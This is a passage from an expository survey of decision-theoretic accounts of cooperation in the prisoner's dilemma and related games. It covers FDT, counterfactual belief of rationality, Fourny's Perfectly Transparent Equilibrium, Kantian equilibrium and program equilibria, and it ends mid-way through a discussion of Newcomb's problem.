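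FDT also has a logical problem. If A's procedure outputs "cooperate" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. There is no possible world in which it outputs "defect" on that input, and so no closest one. By Lewis's rule for impossible suppositions, "if the procedure had output 'defect', A would have got 1" and "if the procedure had output 'defect', A would have got 5" are both automatically true, so A can't use them to work out what defecting is worth.

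Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and call this the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. They first consider an operator that would update A's beliefs as if a given logical sentence were true, but say it isn't clear how to define one. Instead, they assume that the graph G already shows what depends on the output of her procedure. If B's choice depends on that output in the graph, then A should cooperate. But a critic of FDT would reject that graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing the right one, which they describe as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

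The difficulty is greater for players who are not exact copies. The variable FDT(P, G, x) includes A's beliefs and observations. If B has seen something different, he is running the procedure on a different input and may get a different output. The graph would have to show how the two outputs are related.

A cannot avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would have happened if she had used a different procedure. She could have used one, but she would still have to suppose that her copy, or anyone predicting her, behaved as if her actual procedure had given a different output.

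Yudkowsky and Soares see the problem as technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison helps while A does not know what her procedure will output, but it helps less once she has worked out that it outputs "cooperate", because she then has to suppose something she knows is impossible.

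### The argument from symmetry

These theories also help assess Lawrence Davis's argument from symmetry. Like Hofstadter's, it starts from the claim that rational players in the same situation will choose alike. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) describes Davis's argument as an attempt to show that rationality requires cooperation under certain conditions.

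The objection is that "we will choose alike" does not entail "if I defected, you would too." The first statement is about what will happen, while the second is about what would happen if I defected, whether or not I do. Suppose A is certain that she will cooperate and that B would cooperate whatever she did. She is then certain that they will choose alike, but also believes that she would get 5 if she defected.

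Lewis's version of CDT shows how much this matters. Under his theory, a player divides her probability among hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on her choice. Suppose A gives probability m to "B would do whatever I did" and the rest to "B would cooperate whatever I did." Cooperating is worth 3, and defecting is worth

m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m.

Cooperating is better only if m is above 1/2. But A can be certain that B will match her if she in fact cooperates, whatever m is, so her confidence that they will choose alike does not determine what she should do.

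One reply is to make the players more alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the extreme case, in which A's partner is an exact replica, wired so that the two *necessarily* do the same thing. If they match in every possible world, they also match in the closest world where A defects, so "if I defected, you would too" does follow.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what kind of necessity makes the replicas match. If only the laws of nature make them match, Lewis can still consider a world in which a small miracle makes A alone defect. If logic guarantees that their shared procedure gives the same output for both, the procedure could not have output "defect" when it in fact outputs "cooperate". A's body could still have failed to carry out that output, but B would still have cooperated.

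Fourny avoids the gap in the symmetry argument by assuming that the players predict each other correctly in all possible worlds, including the one where A defects. This is stronger than assuming that they will in fact choose alike. EDT also avoids the gap, because A needs only the probability that B defects given that A defects, and no counterfactual.

Another worry is that A, having concluded that she and B will both cooperate, will notice that she could get 5 by defecting and change her mind. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same worry about Newcomb's problem. Under FDT, a player who considers acting differently has to imagine her decision procedure giving a different output. If A's reasoning ended in defection, B's would too, and they would each get 1. A causal decision theorist can agree that the twins will act alike but still hold that, if B is in fact going to cooperate, A would get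 5 by defecting.

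## Can it be rational to cooperate because the other player would have acted differently?

Counterfactual theories disagree about what an exact copy of A would have done if she had chosen differently. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, let each player answer this question with her own beliefs about how the others would respond if she changed her strategy. They then work out which choices such beliefs can make rational. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, meaning that the others would keep their strategies if one player changed hers, whereas a translucent player believes that the others might change theirs too.

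### A decision that might leak

Halpern and Pass imagine two large firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small gain and being sued costs a great deal, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board behind closed doors, but news of the decision might leak and lead the other firm to change its plans. Individuals can have the same worry, since guilt may show on a person's face. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use such beliefs to explain why people cooperate.

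With the standard payoffs, suppose A is certain that B intends to cooperate, but thinks that if she decided to defect, B would find out with probability ε and then defect too. Cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5 − 4ε, so cooperating is at least as good when ε is at least 1/2. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), so raising T, the lone defector's payoff, from 5 to 7 raises the threshold to 2/3.

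A also has to be fairly confident that B means to cooperate. If she gives this a probability of q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q(1 − ε), because a leak lowers her payoff only if B was going to cooperate. For cooperating to be worth at least as much as defecting, the chance of a leak, ε, has to be at least (1 + q)/(4q). That is 3/4 when q is 1/2. When q is below 1/3, defecting is worth more even if a leak is certain.

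Players can also arrange a leak on purpose. Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, adapts an example in which two prisoners share a lawyer who attends all their negotiations with the prosecutor. The lawyer advises each prisoner to confess if the other already has, and otherwise to stay silent. He tells them nothing else, so a prisoner who is advised to stay silent doesn't know whether he is deciding first or second. If he thinks the two are equally likely, his average payoff from confessing is 3, because he gets 1 if he is first, since his partner will then confess too, and 5 if he is second. He also gets 3 if both stay silent. The lawyer works like a leak with a probability of 1/2, which is just enough to support cooperation on the standard payoffs.

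In both stories, A's decision causally affects B's, so even a causal decision theorist can agree that A should cooperate. In Hofstadter's case, neither player's decision affects the other's. But Halpern and Pass's model can represent his players too, because it doesn't include A's reason for believing that B would respond. She might believe it because of a leak, because B is her copy, or for no good reason.

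### States, beliefs and closest states

The model has a finite set of states. Each state specifies every player's strategy and the probabilities she assigns to the states. Each player is always certain of her own strategy and beliefs.

Like a type space, this leaves out what A thinks B would do if A acted differently. To represent that, Halpern and Pass add a closest-state function, f. For a state ω, a player i and a strategy σ′, f(ω, i, σ′) is the state that would result if i switched to σ′ in ω. Player i must use σ′ in the resulting state, and if she already uses σ′ in ω, the result must be ω itself. The other players may do anything in the resulting state. Halpern and Pass think of that state as the end of a chain reaction in which the others respond to the switch and then to each other's responses.

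The function gives a single state, so the players' uncertainty about whether a decision to defect would leak is represented by having more than one possible state. In the example, A considers two states possible, and both players cooperate in each. In the first, to which A gives probability ε, a decision by A to defect would leak, so the closest state in which A defects is one where B defects too. In the second, to which A gives probability 1 − ε, the decision would not leak, and B would still cooperate.

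Player i is rational in a state where she plays σᵢ if, for every alternative σ′,

Σ Pᵢ(ω) · uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(ω)) ≥ Σ Pᵢ(ω) · uᵢ(σ′, σ₋ᵢ(f(ω, i, σ′))).

Both sums run over all the states ω. Pᵢ(ω) is the probability she gives to ω, and σ₋ᵢ(ω) is what the others do in ω. The left side is the payoff she expects from her actual strategy. The right side is the payoff she would expect from σ′, using for each ω what the others do in the closest state where she plays σ′. The standard test of rationality uses σ₋ᵢ(ω) on both sides. In the leak example, the new test becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4ε.

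### Rational choices and reasonable beliefs

A choice can be rational given a player's beliefs even if those beliefs are foolish. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno gives the example of Ann, who becomes convinced by a popular reading of the Mayan calendar that the world will end in December 2012. She drops out of college and spends all her savings on travel. Her choice is the best one given what she believes, so anyone who calls it irrational has to object to her belief.

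If player A believes that B would cooperate if she cooperated and defect if she defected, she is right to cooperate given that belief. Bonanno finds that the belief violates no principle of logical coherence, so a critic needs some other reason to reject it. The usual reason is that A has no causal influence over B's choice. Bonanno cites William Harper and Robert Stalnaker, who hold that the independence of the players' choices is part of what a payoff table means. The corresponding rule for beliefs is that A must consider the same choices by B possible whichever way she acts, which rules out the belief that B would match her.

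Harper and Stalnaker could add that if a decision may leak, the payoff table leaves out part of the game, B's chance to find out and respond. Halpern and Pass considered writing out the full game, but they would have had to specify how likely each leak is, how players respond to leaks, how those responses leak in turn, and what it means to intend an action that one may still revise. They found it simpler to keep the original table and give the players beliefs about one another's responses. That is a reasonable way to model a leak, but it doesn't answer the objection when there is no leak and the players are merely alike.

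### Common counterfactual belief of rationality

If A may believe anything about B's responses, she can justify strange choices by expecting strange responses. Halpern and Pass limit this by requiring her to believe that B would respond rationally. Common counterfactual belief of rationality holds in a state if

1. every player is rational;
2. every player is certain that the others are rational, and that they would still be rational if she switched to any other strategy;
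3. every player is certain, again whatever she did, that the others meet the first two conditions, and so on without end.

The more usual assumption, common belief of rationality, covers only what players believe about the actual state. A can therefore believe that B is rational but would stop being rational if A changed strategy.

A player need not believe that *she* would be rational if she switched. If she cooperates because she thinks it is better than defecting, we can hardly expect her to think that defecting would also be rational.

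### Minimax domination

Halpern and Pass's main theorem identifies the strategies that players can use under this assumption. A strategy σ is minimax dominated if some other strategy σ′ has a worst possible payoff above σ's best possible payoff:

min uᵢ(σ′, τ₋ᵢ) > max uᵢ(σ, τ₋ᵢ),

where the minimum and the maximum each range over everything the others might do, τ₋ᵢ. This is much harder to satisfy than ordinary dominance, which compares the two strategies against the *same* choice by the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting dominates cooperating in the ordinary sense. But the worst payoff from defecting is 1 and the best payoff from cooperating is 3, so cooperating is not minimax dominated. Neither is defecting, whose best payoff is 5.

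The theorem states that common counterfactual belief of rationality permits exactly the strategies that survive when one repeatedly removes all minimax dominated strategies, including any that become dominated as the game shrinks, until none are left. A minimax dominated strategy can't be rational, because its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. A player can justify any other strategy by believing that the others are now doing what suits her best and that they would do what suits her worst if she switched. The removals have to be repeated because she must also believe that the others would be rational after her switch, so she can't expect them to respond with a strategy that has already been removed.

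Repeated elimination can narrow the possibilities a great deal. In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Each receives the smaller of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so 1 is eliminated first. Announcing 2 then yields at most 2, while any higher number yields at least 2.5, so 2 is eliminated next. After k − 1 rounds, only k remains.

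The result depends on letting the other players respond when one player switches strategy. Deviations are unilateral if the closest-state function changes only the switching player's strategy and leaves the others' strategies and beliefs alone. Halpern and Pass prove that when all deviations are unilateral, common counterfactual belief of rationality permits exactly the rationalizable strategies. These are the strategies left after repeatedly removing every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defecting is rationalizable.

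*Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* illustrates the procedure with a symmetric game in which each player has three actions:

| | B plays x | B plays y | B plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays x** | 9, 9 | 8, 6 | 5, 1 |
| **A plays y** | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 4, 2 |
| **A plays z** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Player A gets at most 3 from z, at least 4 from y and at least 5 from x, so z is minimax dominated. Action y survives the first round because it can yield 7, while x can yield as little as 5. Once z is eliminated for both players, x yields at least 8 and y at most 7, so y is eliminated too. The remaining action, x, is also the superrational choice, because when both players choose the same action, the payoffs are 9 for x, 7 for y and 3 for z. This agreement is a weak test, because x also dominates the other two actions in the ordinary sense.

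### When the players know each other's strategies

A player may use a surviving strategy because she is wrong about what the others are doing. To rule this out, Halpern and Pass also assume that everyone knows everyone else's strategy. Under this assumption, common counterfactual belief of rationality allows exactly the outcomes that are individually rational in the game that remains after all the removals. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least what she can guarantee herself whatever the others do.

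In the prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to remove, and each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. A lone cooperator gets 0, so the only permitted outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Hofstadter's player compares the same two outcomes, although this result doesn't assume that the players are alike. The outcomes don't match in every symmetric game. In the earlier version of Chicken, a driver can guarantee herself −1 by yielding, so the outcome in which one driver yields and gets −1 while the other goes straight and gets 1 is individually rational.

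The order of the two conditions matters. In the three-action game, a player can guarantee herself 5 by playing x, so it is individually rational in the full game for both to play y and get 7. Suppose A plays y because she believes B would respond to x with z, which would leave her with 5. Ordinary common belief of rationality allows this, and Halpern and Pass prove that it allows every individually rational outcome of the original game. Common *counterfactual* belief of rationality rules out A's belief, because B would be irrational to carry out a punishment that gives him 1, and he could never get more than 3 from z.

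### Does the superrational profile survive?

Fourny proves that in any symmetric game, the superrational profile both survives the removals and is individually rational. The proof is short. Let a* be the action that all the players use in the profile, and let a be any action. Then for every player i,

max uᵢ(a*, τ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a*, …, a*) ≥ uᵢ(a, …, a) ≥ min uᵢ(a, τ₋ᵢ).

The first step holds because the best payoff from a* is at least as high as its payoff when everyone plays a*. The second holds by the definition of a superrational profile. The third holds because the payoff when everyone plays a is at least as high as the worst payoff from a. So the worst payoff from a is never above the best payoff from a*, and no action minimax dominates a*. Since the game is symmetric, each round removes the same actions for every player and leaves a smaller symmetric game. The action a* is still best on that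 game's diagonal, so it survives every later round by the same argument.

The last two steps also show that the profile is individually rational. It gives each player at least the worst payoff from every action a, and therefore at least the highest of these worst payoffs, which is the most she can guarantee herself. The same argument applies to the game that remains after the removals, so superrational play is possible under common counterfactual belief of rationality even if everyone knows everyone else's strategy.

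The paper concludes that Halpern and Pass's framework captures the behaviour Hofstadter described. This is weak support for superrationality, because the framework permits both actions in the prisoner's dilemma and so would capture almost any behaviour there. Mutual defection also survives minimax domination and is individually rational. Even in Hi-Lo, where both players want to choose high together, neither choice is minimax dominated, since low can pay 1 and high can pay 0. The mismatched outcomes, which give both players nothing, are individually rational too, because neither player can guarantee herself more than zero. Fourny later calls minimax domination a weak criterion because most strategies survive it in many games.

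### If each player always mirrors the other

Fourny's theorems compare outcomes but not the beliefs that lead to them. A superrational player believes that the others would do whatever she did. The following worked example, which is not a published result, checks whether two players in the prisoner's dilemma can both hold that belief under common counterfactual belief of rationality.

Players who always mirror each other can be represented with just two states: CC, where both cooperate, and DD, where both defect. If either player switched actions in one state, they would be in the other. Each player is certain of her own action, and each action occurs in only one state, so she is also certain which state she is in.

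In CC, both players are rational, since each gets 3 and believes that switching would bring 1. In DD, both are irrational, since each gets 1 and believes that switching would bring 3. Common counterfactual belief of rationality therefore fails in CC, even though both players are doing what Hofstadter recommends for the reason he gives. It requires A to believe that B would still be rational if she defected, but if she defected they would be in DD, where B is irrational.

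Bonanno uses the same two states to show that mirroring beliefs are coherent, but spells out the beliefs of only one player. The problem appears when the second player has them too. To work out what defecting is worth, A supposes that B defects along with her, and if he also expects her to mirror him, she is supposing that he makes a mistake. Hofstadter's player does something similar when she supposes that reason had dictated defection. (Fourny, who assumes that everyone is rational in every possible world, makes room for such suppositions by admitting impossible worlds.)

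The condition can hold if the players mirror each other in one direction only. An example adds two states, CD, in which A cooperates and B defects, and DC, in which A defects and B cooperates. In every state, each player is certain that the other makes the same choice.

| State | A is certain of | B is certain of | Result if A switched | Result if B switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | CC | DD | DD |
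| CD | CC | DD | DD | CC |
| DC | DD | CC | CC | DD |
| DD | DD | DD | CD | DC |

If a player leaves mutual cooperation, the other follows, but if a player leaves mutual defection, the other goes on defecting.

This structure meets all of Halpern and Pass's conditions. Each player is certain of her own action. For example, A cooperates in CD and is certain of CC, where she also cooperates. Each is also certain of her own beliefs, since A has the same beliefs in CC as in CD, and the same beliefs in DC as in DD. B's beliefs work in the same way. A player who switches actions takes the new action in the resulting state, and a player who keeps her action stays in the same state.

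Every player is also rational in every state. Anyone who cooperates believes she is in CC, where she gets 3 and would get 1 by switching. Anyone who defects believes she is in DD, where she gets 1 and would get 0 by switching. So each player is certain that the other is rational and would remain so whatever she herself did. This satisfies the second condition in every state, so the third holds too, and so on. Common counterfactual belief of rationality therefore holds in all four states, including CC.

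Oddly, if A left mutual defection, she would be in CD, where she would wrongly believe that B was cooperating too. Halpern and Pass also have a stricter model, in which the beliefs a player would have after switching must match what she now thinks would happen. The structure meets this requirement if we change it slightly so that a lone cooperator knows she is alone. She is then irrational, since she gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting, but the rationality condition still holds in CC and DD because it requires only the *other* player to be rational after a switch. Bonanno describes the same choice in general terms, noting that when we suppose a player had acted differently, we may have to give up either her beliefs about the other player or her rationality.

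In both versions, A can rationally cooperate because B would have defected if she had defected, and she can believe throughout that he would have been rational to do so. But this condition also holds when both players defect (DD), so it doesn't favour cooperation over defection. The one-way pattern, in which B would follow A into defecting but not into cooperating, also fits a case where B learns A's choice in advance better than one where he is her exact copy. A self-interested player who learns that A will defect does best to defect, and he still does best to defect if he learns that she has switched to cooperating. An exact copy who would have joined A in defecting should, for the same reason, have joined her in cooperating.

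## Can the reasoning extend to games in which players are not in the same position?

Hofstadter's rule has each player compare the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. If the players have different actions or payoffs, it is unclear which of A's actions counts as "the same" as which of B's. Fourny works through a game of this kind:

| | B: left | B: centre | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|
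| **A: top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **A: middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **A: bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

If we pair top with left, middle with centre and bottom with right, the diagonal payoffs are (6, 8), (0, 7) and (5, 6), and both players prefer (6, 8). If we pair top with centre, middle with left and bottom with right, they are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 6), and both prefer (5, 6). If we pair top with right, middle with centre and bottom with left, they are (4, 4), (0, 7) and (7, 0), and the players disagree about which is best. Nothing in the game favours one pairing over the others, so an extension of superrationality has to replace the diagonal.

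### Rational and predictable in every possible world

Fourny's solution, the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, rests on two assumptions from Jean-Pierre Dupuy. The first is that all players are rational in every possible world, including worlds in which one of them chooses differently. This goes further than Halpern and Pass, who require A to believe that B would still be rational if A switched, but not that A herself would be. The second is that the players know each other's strategies in every possible world, so if A had chosen differently, B would have known.

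In the prisoner's dilemma, these assumptions lead to cooperation without relying on symmetry. Suppose A cooperates, knowing that B defects. She gets 0, but she would have got at least 1 by defecting, whatever B did, so she is irrational. The same goes for B, so one player cannot cooperate while the other defects. Now suppose both defect. If A had cooperated, B would have cooperated too, because she cannot be the only one to cooperate. She would have got 3 instead of 1, so defecting is irrational.

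That leaves mutual cooperation, but Fourny still has to show that cooperating is rational. If A had defected, B could not have cooperated, because he would have known he was getting 0 when he could have had at least 1. Both would have defected, and A would have got 1 instead of 3. So B's choice changes with A's because a mismatch would make one of them irrational, not because he thinks as she does.

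### Eliminating outcomes round by round

For other games, Fourny repeats the test for an individually rational outcome, one that gives each player at least what she can guarantee herself. Let S₀ contain every outcome of the game and Sₖ the outcomes left after round k. Player i's threshold in round k is

mᵢ = maxₐ min { uᵢ(a, τ₋ᵢ) : (a, τ₋ᵢ) is in Sₖ₋₁ }.

An action's worst payoff is the lowest the player gets in the remaining outcomes where she takes that action, and her threshold is the highest of these worst payoffs. An action with no remaining outcomes is ignored. Sₖ consists of the remaining outcomes that give every player at least her threshold, and the procedure stops when one outcome or none is left.

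In the three-by-three game, the worst payoffs are:

| Action | Worst payoff in round 1 | Worst payoff in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: top | 1 | 6 |
| A: middle | 0 | none left |
| A: bottom | 5 | 5 |
| B: left | 0 | 8 |
| B: centre | 2 | 5 |
| B: right | 3 | 6 |

In round 1 the thresholds are 5 for A and 3 for B, and only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) meet both. In round 2 they rise to 6 and 8, which leaves only (6, 8). Both players prefer that outcome to the game's only Nash equilibrium, (5, 6), in which A plays bottom and B plays right.

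In Fourny's equilibrium, A plays top even though bottom strictly dominates it, just as she plays a dominated action when she cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. With B's choice fixed at left, she would get 7 from bottom instead of 6. Fourny replies that B would then have got 0, so he would have chosen something else.

But the two assumptions don't determine what B would have chosen. After round 1, A's switch to bottom could lead to (5, 6) or (8, 5). A is right to play top if switching would have led to (5, 6), but she would have done better by switching if the result had been (8, 5). Round 2 rules out both outcomes, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other. The procedure uses the outcome that is worse for A, which amounts to an additional assumption about how B would respond. This assumption isn't needed in the prisoner's dilemma, because each action has only one remaining outcome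 after round 1.

### What Fourny proves, and where the equilibrium fails to exist

Fourny proves three results for games without ties, meaning games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

- **There is at most one equilibrium.** If two or more outcomes remain, some player has at least two actions left. Without ties, their worst payoffs differ, so her threshold is above the lower one, and the next round removes the outcome that gives it.
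- **The equilibrium is Pareto optimal**, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Such an outcome would have met every threshold that the equilibrium met, so both would have survived.
- **In a symmetric game, the equilibrium is the superrational profile.** If it were off the diagonal, swapping the players' roles would give a second equilibrium. So it lies on the diagonal, and since it is Pareto optimal, it must be the best outcome there.

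The third result holds only if an equilibrium exists, and Chicken has none. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver can guarantee at least −1 by yielding, so round 1 removes only the crash. After that, going straight always gives a driver 1, because the other driver must be yielding. Each driver's threshold therefore rises to 1, and round 2 removes every remaining outcome because none gives 1 to both drivers.

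In Chicken, superrational drivers both yield, because each thinks that if she went straight, the other would too. Under Fourny's assumptions, the other driver would still yield if she went straight, since a crash would be irrational for him. These assumptions agree with Hofstadter's mirroring in the prisoner's dilemma but contradict it in Chicken. In symmetric games without ties, Fourny's equilibrium never selects a different outcome from superrationality, but it doesn't preserve the reasoning behind the choice.

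In a sample of 12 million three-by-three games, 9 million had an equilibrium under Fourny's procedure. In just over 8,000 of those, the equilibrium included a strategy that Halpern and Pass's procedure removes. This can happen because their procedure deletes whole strategies, while Fourny's deletes single outcomes.

Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Dupuy proved that a related equilibrium always exists in games without ties where the players move in turn and see every earlier move. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) covers both kinds of game, along with games in which players see only some of the earlier moves. There is still at most one equilibrium, and if it exists, it is still Pareto optimal.

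The theory also excludes mixed strategies, so it can't handle the Platonia dilemma, where most outcomes tie at zero and the players need dice.

### Impossible worlds

Fourny's assumptions appear to undermine his argument. A cooperates because mutual defection would have been worse, but the argument also shows that rational players can't both defect. If everyone is rational in every possible world, there is no world in which A defects, so A has nothing to compare cooperation with.

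*Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny, 2018) addresses this by arranging worlds in levels according to how much the players have worked out. When a player considers a different choice, she moves to a world one level down, where the players have ruled out less. At level 1, they treat any change of strategy as possible. Fourny borrows this from the logician Saul Kripke's "non-normal" worlds, in which everything is possible and nothing is necessary. Below these are worlds of a kind introduced by the philosopher Veikko Rantala, which break the laws of logic and where one has to stipulate which statements are true.

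A player is rational if no change of strategy that leads to a possible world would pay her more. In the prisoner's dilemma, Fourny's construction works as follows:

1. At level 1, a player who considers switching expects the worst. Mutual defection is rational because cooperating might bring 0, and mutual cooperation is rational because defecting might bring only 1.
2. At level 2, a player who switches from mutual cooperation arrives at mutual defection on level 1 and gets 1, so cooperating is rational. A player who switches from mutual defection arrives at mutual cooperation and gets 3, so defecting is irrational. No possible world at this level contains mutual defection.
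3. At level 3, a player who considers defecting finds no possible world below in which she does so. Her switch leads to an impossible world, which she ignores.

Fourny proves that an outcome survives k rounds of elimination exactly when the players can reach it at level k of a suitable model. The Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium is the outcome they can reach at every level.

When two players always mirror each other, A can't imagine defecting without supposing that B makes the mistake of defecting too. The levels in Fourny's model solve this problem. B is rational in the world A imagines because, at that level, he hasn't yet worked out that she would match his cooperation.

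However, "if I had defected" now means "if I had defected and we had both reasoned one step less", which is not what players usually mean when they consider defecting. Above level 2, A still cooperates, but no longer because defecting would be worse. In Fourny's construction, the impossible world at level 3 is one in which B still cooperates and A gets 5. A disregards the 5 only because that world is impossible, and a causal decision theorist would object to disregarding it for that reason.

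Fourny conjectures that some such compromise is unavoidable. He thinks no useful model can have players who know all the facts, see all the logical consequences and are rational in every possible world.

### Changing in the same proportion

John Roemer keeps the idea that players act alike but applies it to changes in their actions. In Roemer (2010), *Kantian Equilibrium*, each player chooses how much to contribute. The contributions are in equilibrium if no player would prefer everyone's contribution to be multiplied by the same factor.

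The lecture paper Roemer (2019), *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, illustrates this with people who fish in the same lake. The more the others fish, the less each person catches per hour. If the fishers differ in skill or tastes, they will disagree about how much everyone should fish, so there is no superrational profile. But a fisher who is thinking of fishing 5 percent more can still ask whether she would like everyone to fish 5 percent more. If E lists everyone's fishing effort, E is a *multiplicative Kantian equilibrium* if, for every player i and every factor r ≥ 0,

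uᵢ(E) ≥ uᵢ(rE).

If everyone fishes a positive amount in an equilibrium E, then E is Pareto optimal. Suppose some other list of efforts F were better for someone and worse for nobody. Pick the fisher whose effort in F is the smallest multiple, r, of her effort in E. If everyone scaled their effort in E by r, she would fish as much as in F, and nobody else would fish more than in F. Unless F is just rE, someone else would fish less than in F, so she would prefer rE to F and therefore to E. If F is rE, someone prefers rE to E by assumption. Either way, someone prefers rE to E, so E was not an equilibrium.

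The right kind of change to imagine everyone making depends on how people share what they produce. Hunters who divide their catch equally are tempted to nap while the others hunt. Imagining that everyone adds or subtracts the same amount of effort fixes this, but imagining that everyone scales their effort by the same factor doesn't. A hunter who wants a two-hour nap should therefore ask how she would feel if everyone took one.

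Istrate (2021) notes in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* that superrationality and Roemer's approach share a definition in the symmetric case but justify it differently. A superrational player concludes that the others will do as she does, whereas Roemer's Kantian player values an action as if everyone took it, whatever she expects them to do. Roemer thinks people in the same position do ask what they would like everyone to do, but he considers the multiplicative and additive questions unnatural and offers them as recommendations.

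### What counts as the same change?

The pairing problem arises again in another form, because a proportional change in one quantity need not be a proportional change in another. Sloev and Lianos (2026) show this in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* with two countries that cut pollution. Each country's payoff is the total cut minus its own spending, and country 1 can cut more cheaply. Spending rises exponentially with the size of a country's cut, so doubling both countries' cuts does not double their spending.

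| What the countries would change in proportion | Total cut | Payoff to country 1 | Payoff to country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Nash equilibrium) | 2.30 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Pollution cuts | 3.71 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Spending | 3.70 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Both countries do better in either Kantian outcome than in the Nash equilibrium. But country 1 does better if "doing the same" means cutting pollution in proportion, and country 2 does better if it means spending in proportion. The Nash equilibrium is the same whether the countries choose cuts or spending, because each considers changing only its own choice. Identical players who all contribute the same amount don't face this conflict over what counts as doing the same, since any common way of rescaling their contributions still treats them alike.

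Itai Sher raised the general objection in 2020, arguing that Roemer's approach needs a morally privileged way of measuring actions. Roemer accepts that it does, but regards the choice of measure as part of the model's moral content. This is a fair defence of a moral theory, but it is less help to players who can't consult each other and have only reasoning to go on, because they might choose different measures.

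Which outcomes count as Kantian equilibria also depends heavily on how contributions are measured. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, study games in which payoffs are concave and contributions either always help the others or always hurt them. They prove that for any Pareto-optimal outcome in which everyone contributes something, one can set a minimum contribution for each player so that the outcome is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium when the players scale only what they contribute above their minimums. Kantian reasoning can therefore support any of these outcomes, so the players still need another way, such as bargaining, to choose among them.

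### Choosing a rule for responding

In *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015), a post on the Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has players choose rules for responding to each other. She starts with causal decision theorists who can see each other's programs and rewrite their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, each might adopt a program that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against everything else. Neither then gains by changing her program alone, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium between programs.

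Many worse outcomes are also equilibria. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two that cooperate with probability 0.1 against copies of themselves and defect against any other program. Players using the second pair earn 1.29 each on average, and a player who switches to a different program faces certain defection and gets at most 1.

Kosoy adds two restrictions to remove these outcomes. One is a stability test, in which players make small mistakes. Each player chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(u(a)/T), where u(a) is the option's expected payoff and T is a "temperature" that falls towards zero. As T falls, the mistakes that lose more payoff become rare faster. Kosoy believes this test rules out programs that always defect, since other programs do as well against them and better against everyone else.

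The test doesn't rule out the programs that cooperate 10 percent of the time, because they rely on an endless series of threats. Each program punishes any other rate of cooperation, any failure to make that threat, and so on. The other restriction therefore limits how many layers of threats a rule can contain. A level-1 rule responds only to the other player's action, a level-2 rule responds to her level-1 rule, and so on. With finitely many levels, nobody has a reason to make the highest threat, and without it nobody has a reason to make the threats below it.

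For the prisoner's dilemma at level 1, Kosoy expects players to choose rules that answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, except for a tiny chance of cooperating after a defection. If both players keep responding this way, the occasional cooperation eventually brings them to mutual cooperation, and they stay there. Kosoy believes this is the only level-1 outcome but has not proved it.

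The result also depends on the size of the payoffs. If the lone defector's payoff were 7 instead of 5, both players would want to cooperate slightly less often, as they do under the best mixed strategy on the diagonal.

Kosoy's equilibria exist for every finite game at every level, including games like Chicken where Fourny's equilibrium doesn't exist. The post left open whether they are always Pareto optimal and whether they converge as the level increases. Its only worked example is the prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't show what the proposal recommends when the players' positions differ.

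The program that cooperates only with its copies is close to Hofstadter's original idea. A level-1 rule instead responds to what the other player does, without checking whether she is similar, so the players need to see or predict each other's choices but need not think alike. Kosoy suggests that a player could do this by choosing a rule, then predicting her opponent's action and applying the rule to it. The post concedes that this is "not entirely natural", because the player has to treat her opponent's actions as a special category instead of as just another part of the world.

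## How do the accounts judge Newcomb's problem and similar dilemmas?

Newcomb's problem has only one player, but like a player in the prisoner's dilemma, she has to decide whether to treat her choice as connected to something it can't cause. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are "one and the same problem."

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

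In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two separated prisoners may take or leave $1,000. If one leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000. The first number in each cell is A's payoff in dollars.

| | B leaves the thousand | B takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves the thousand** | 1,000,000, 1,000,000 | 0, 1,001,000 |
| **A takes the thousand** | 1,001,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

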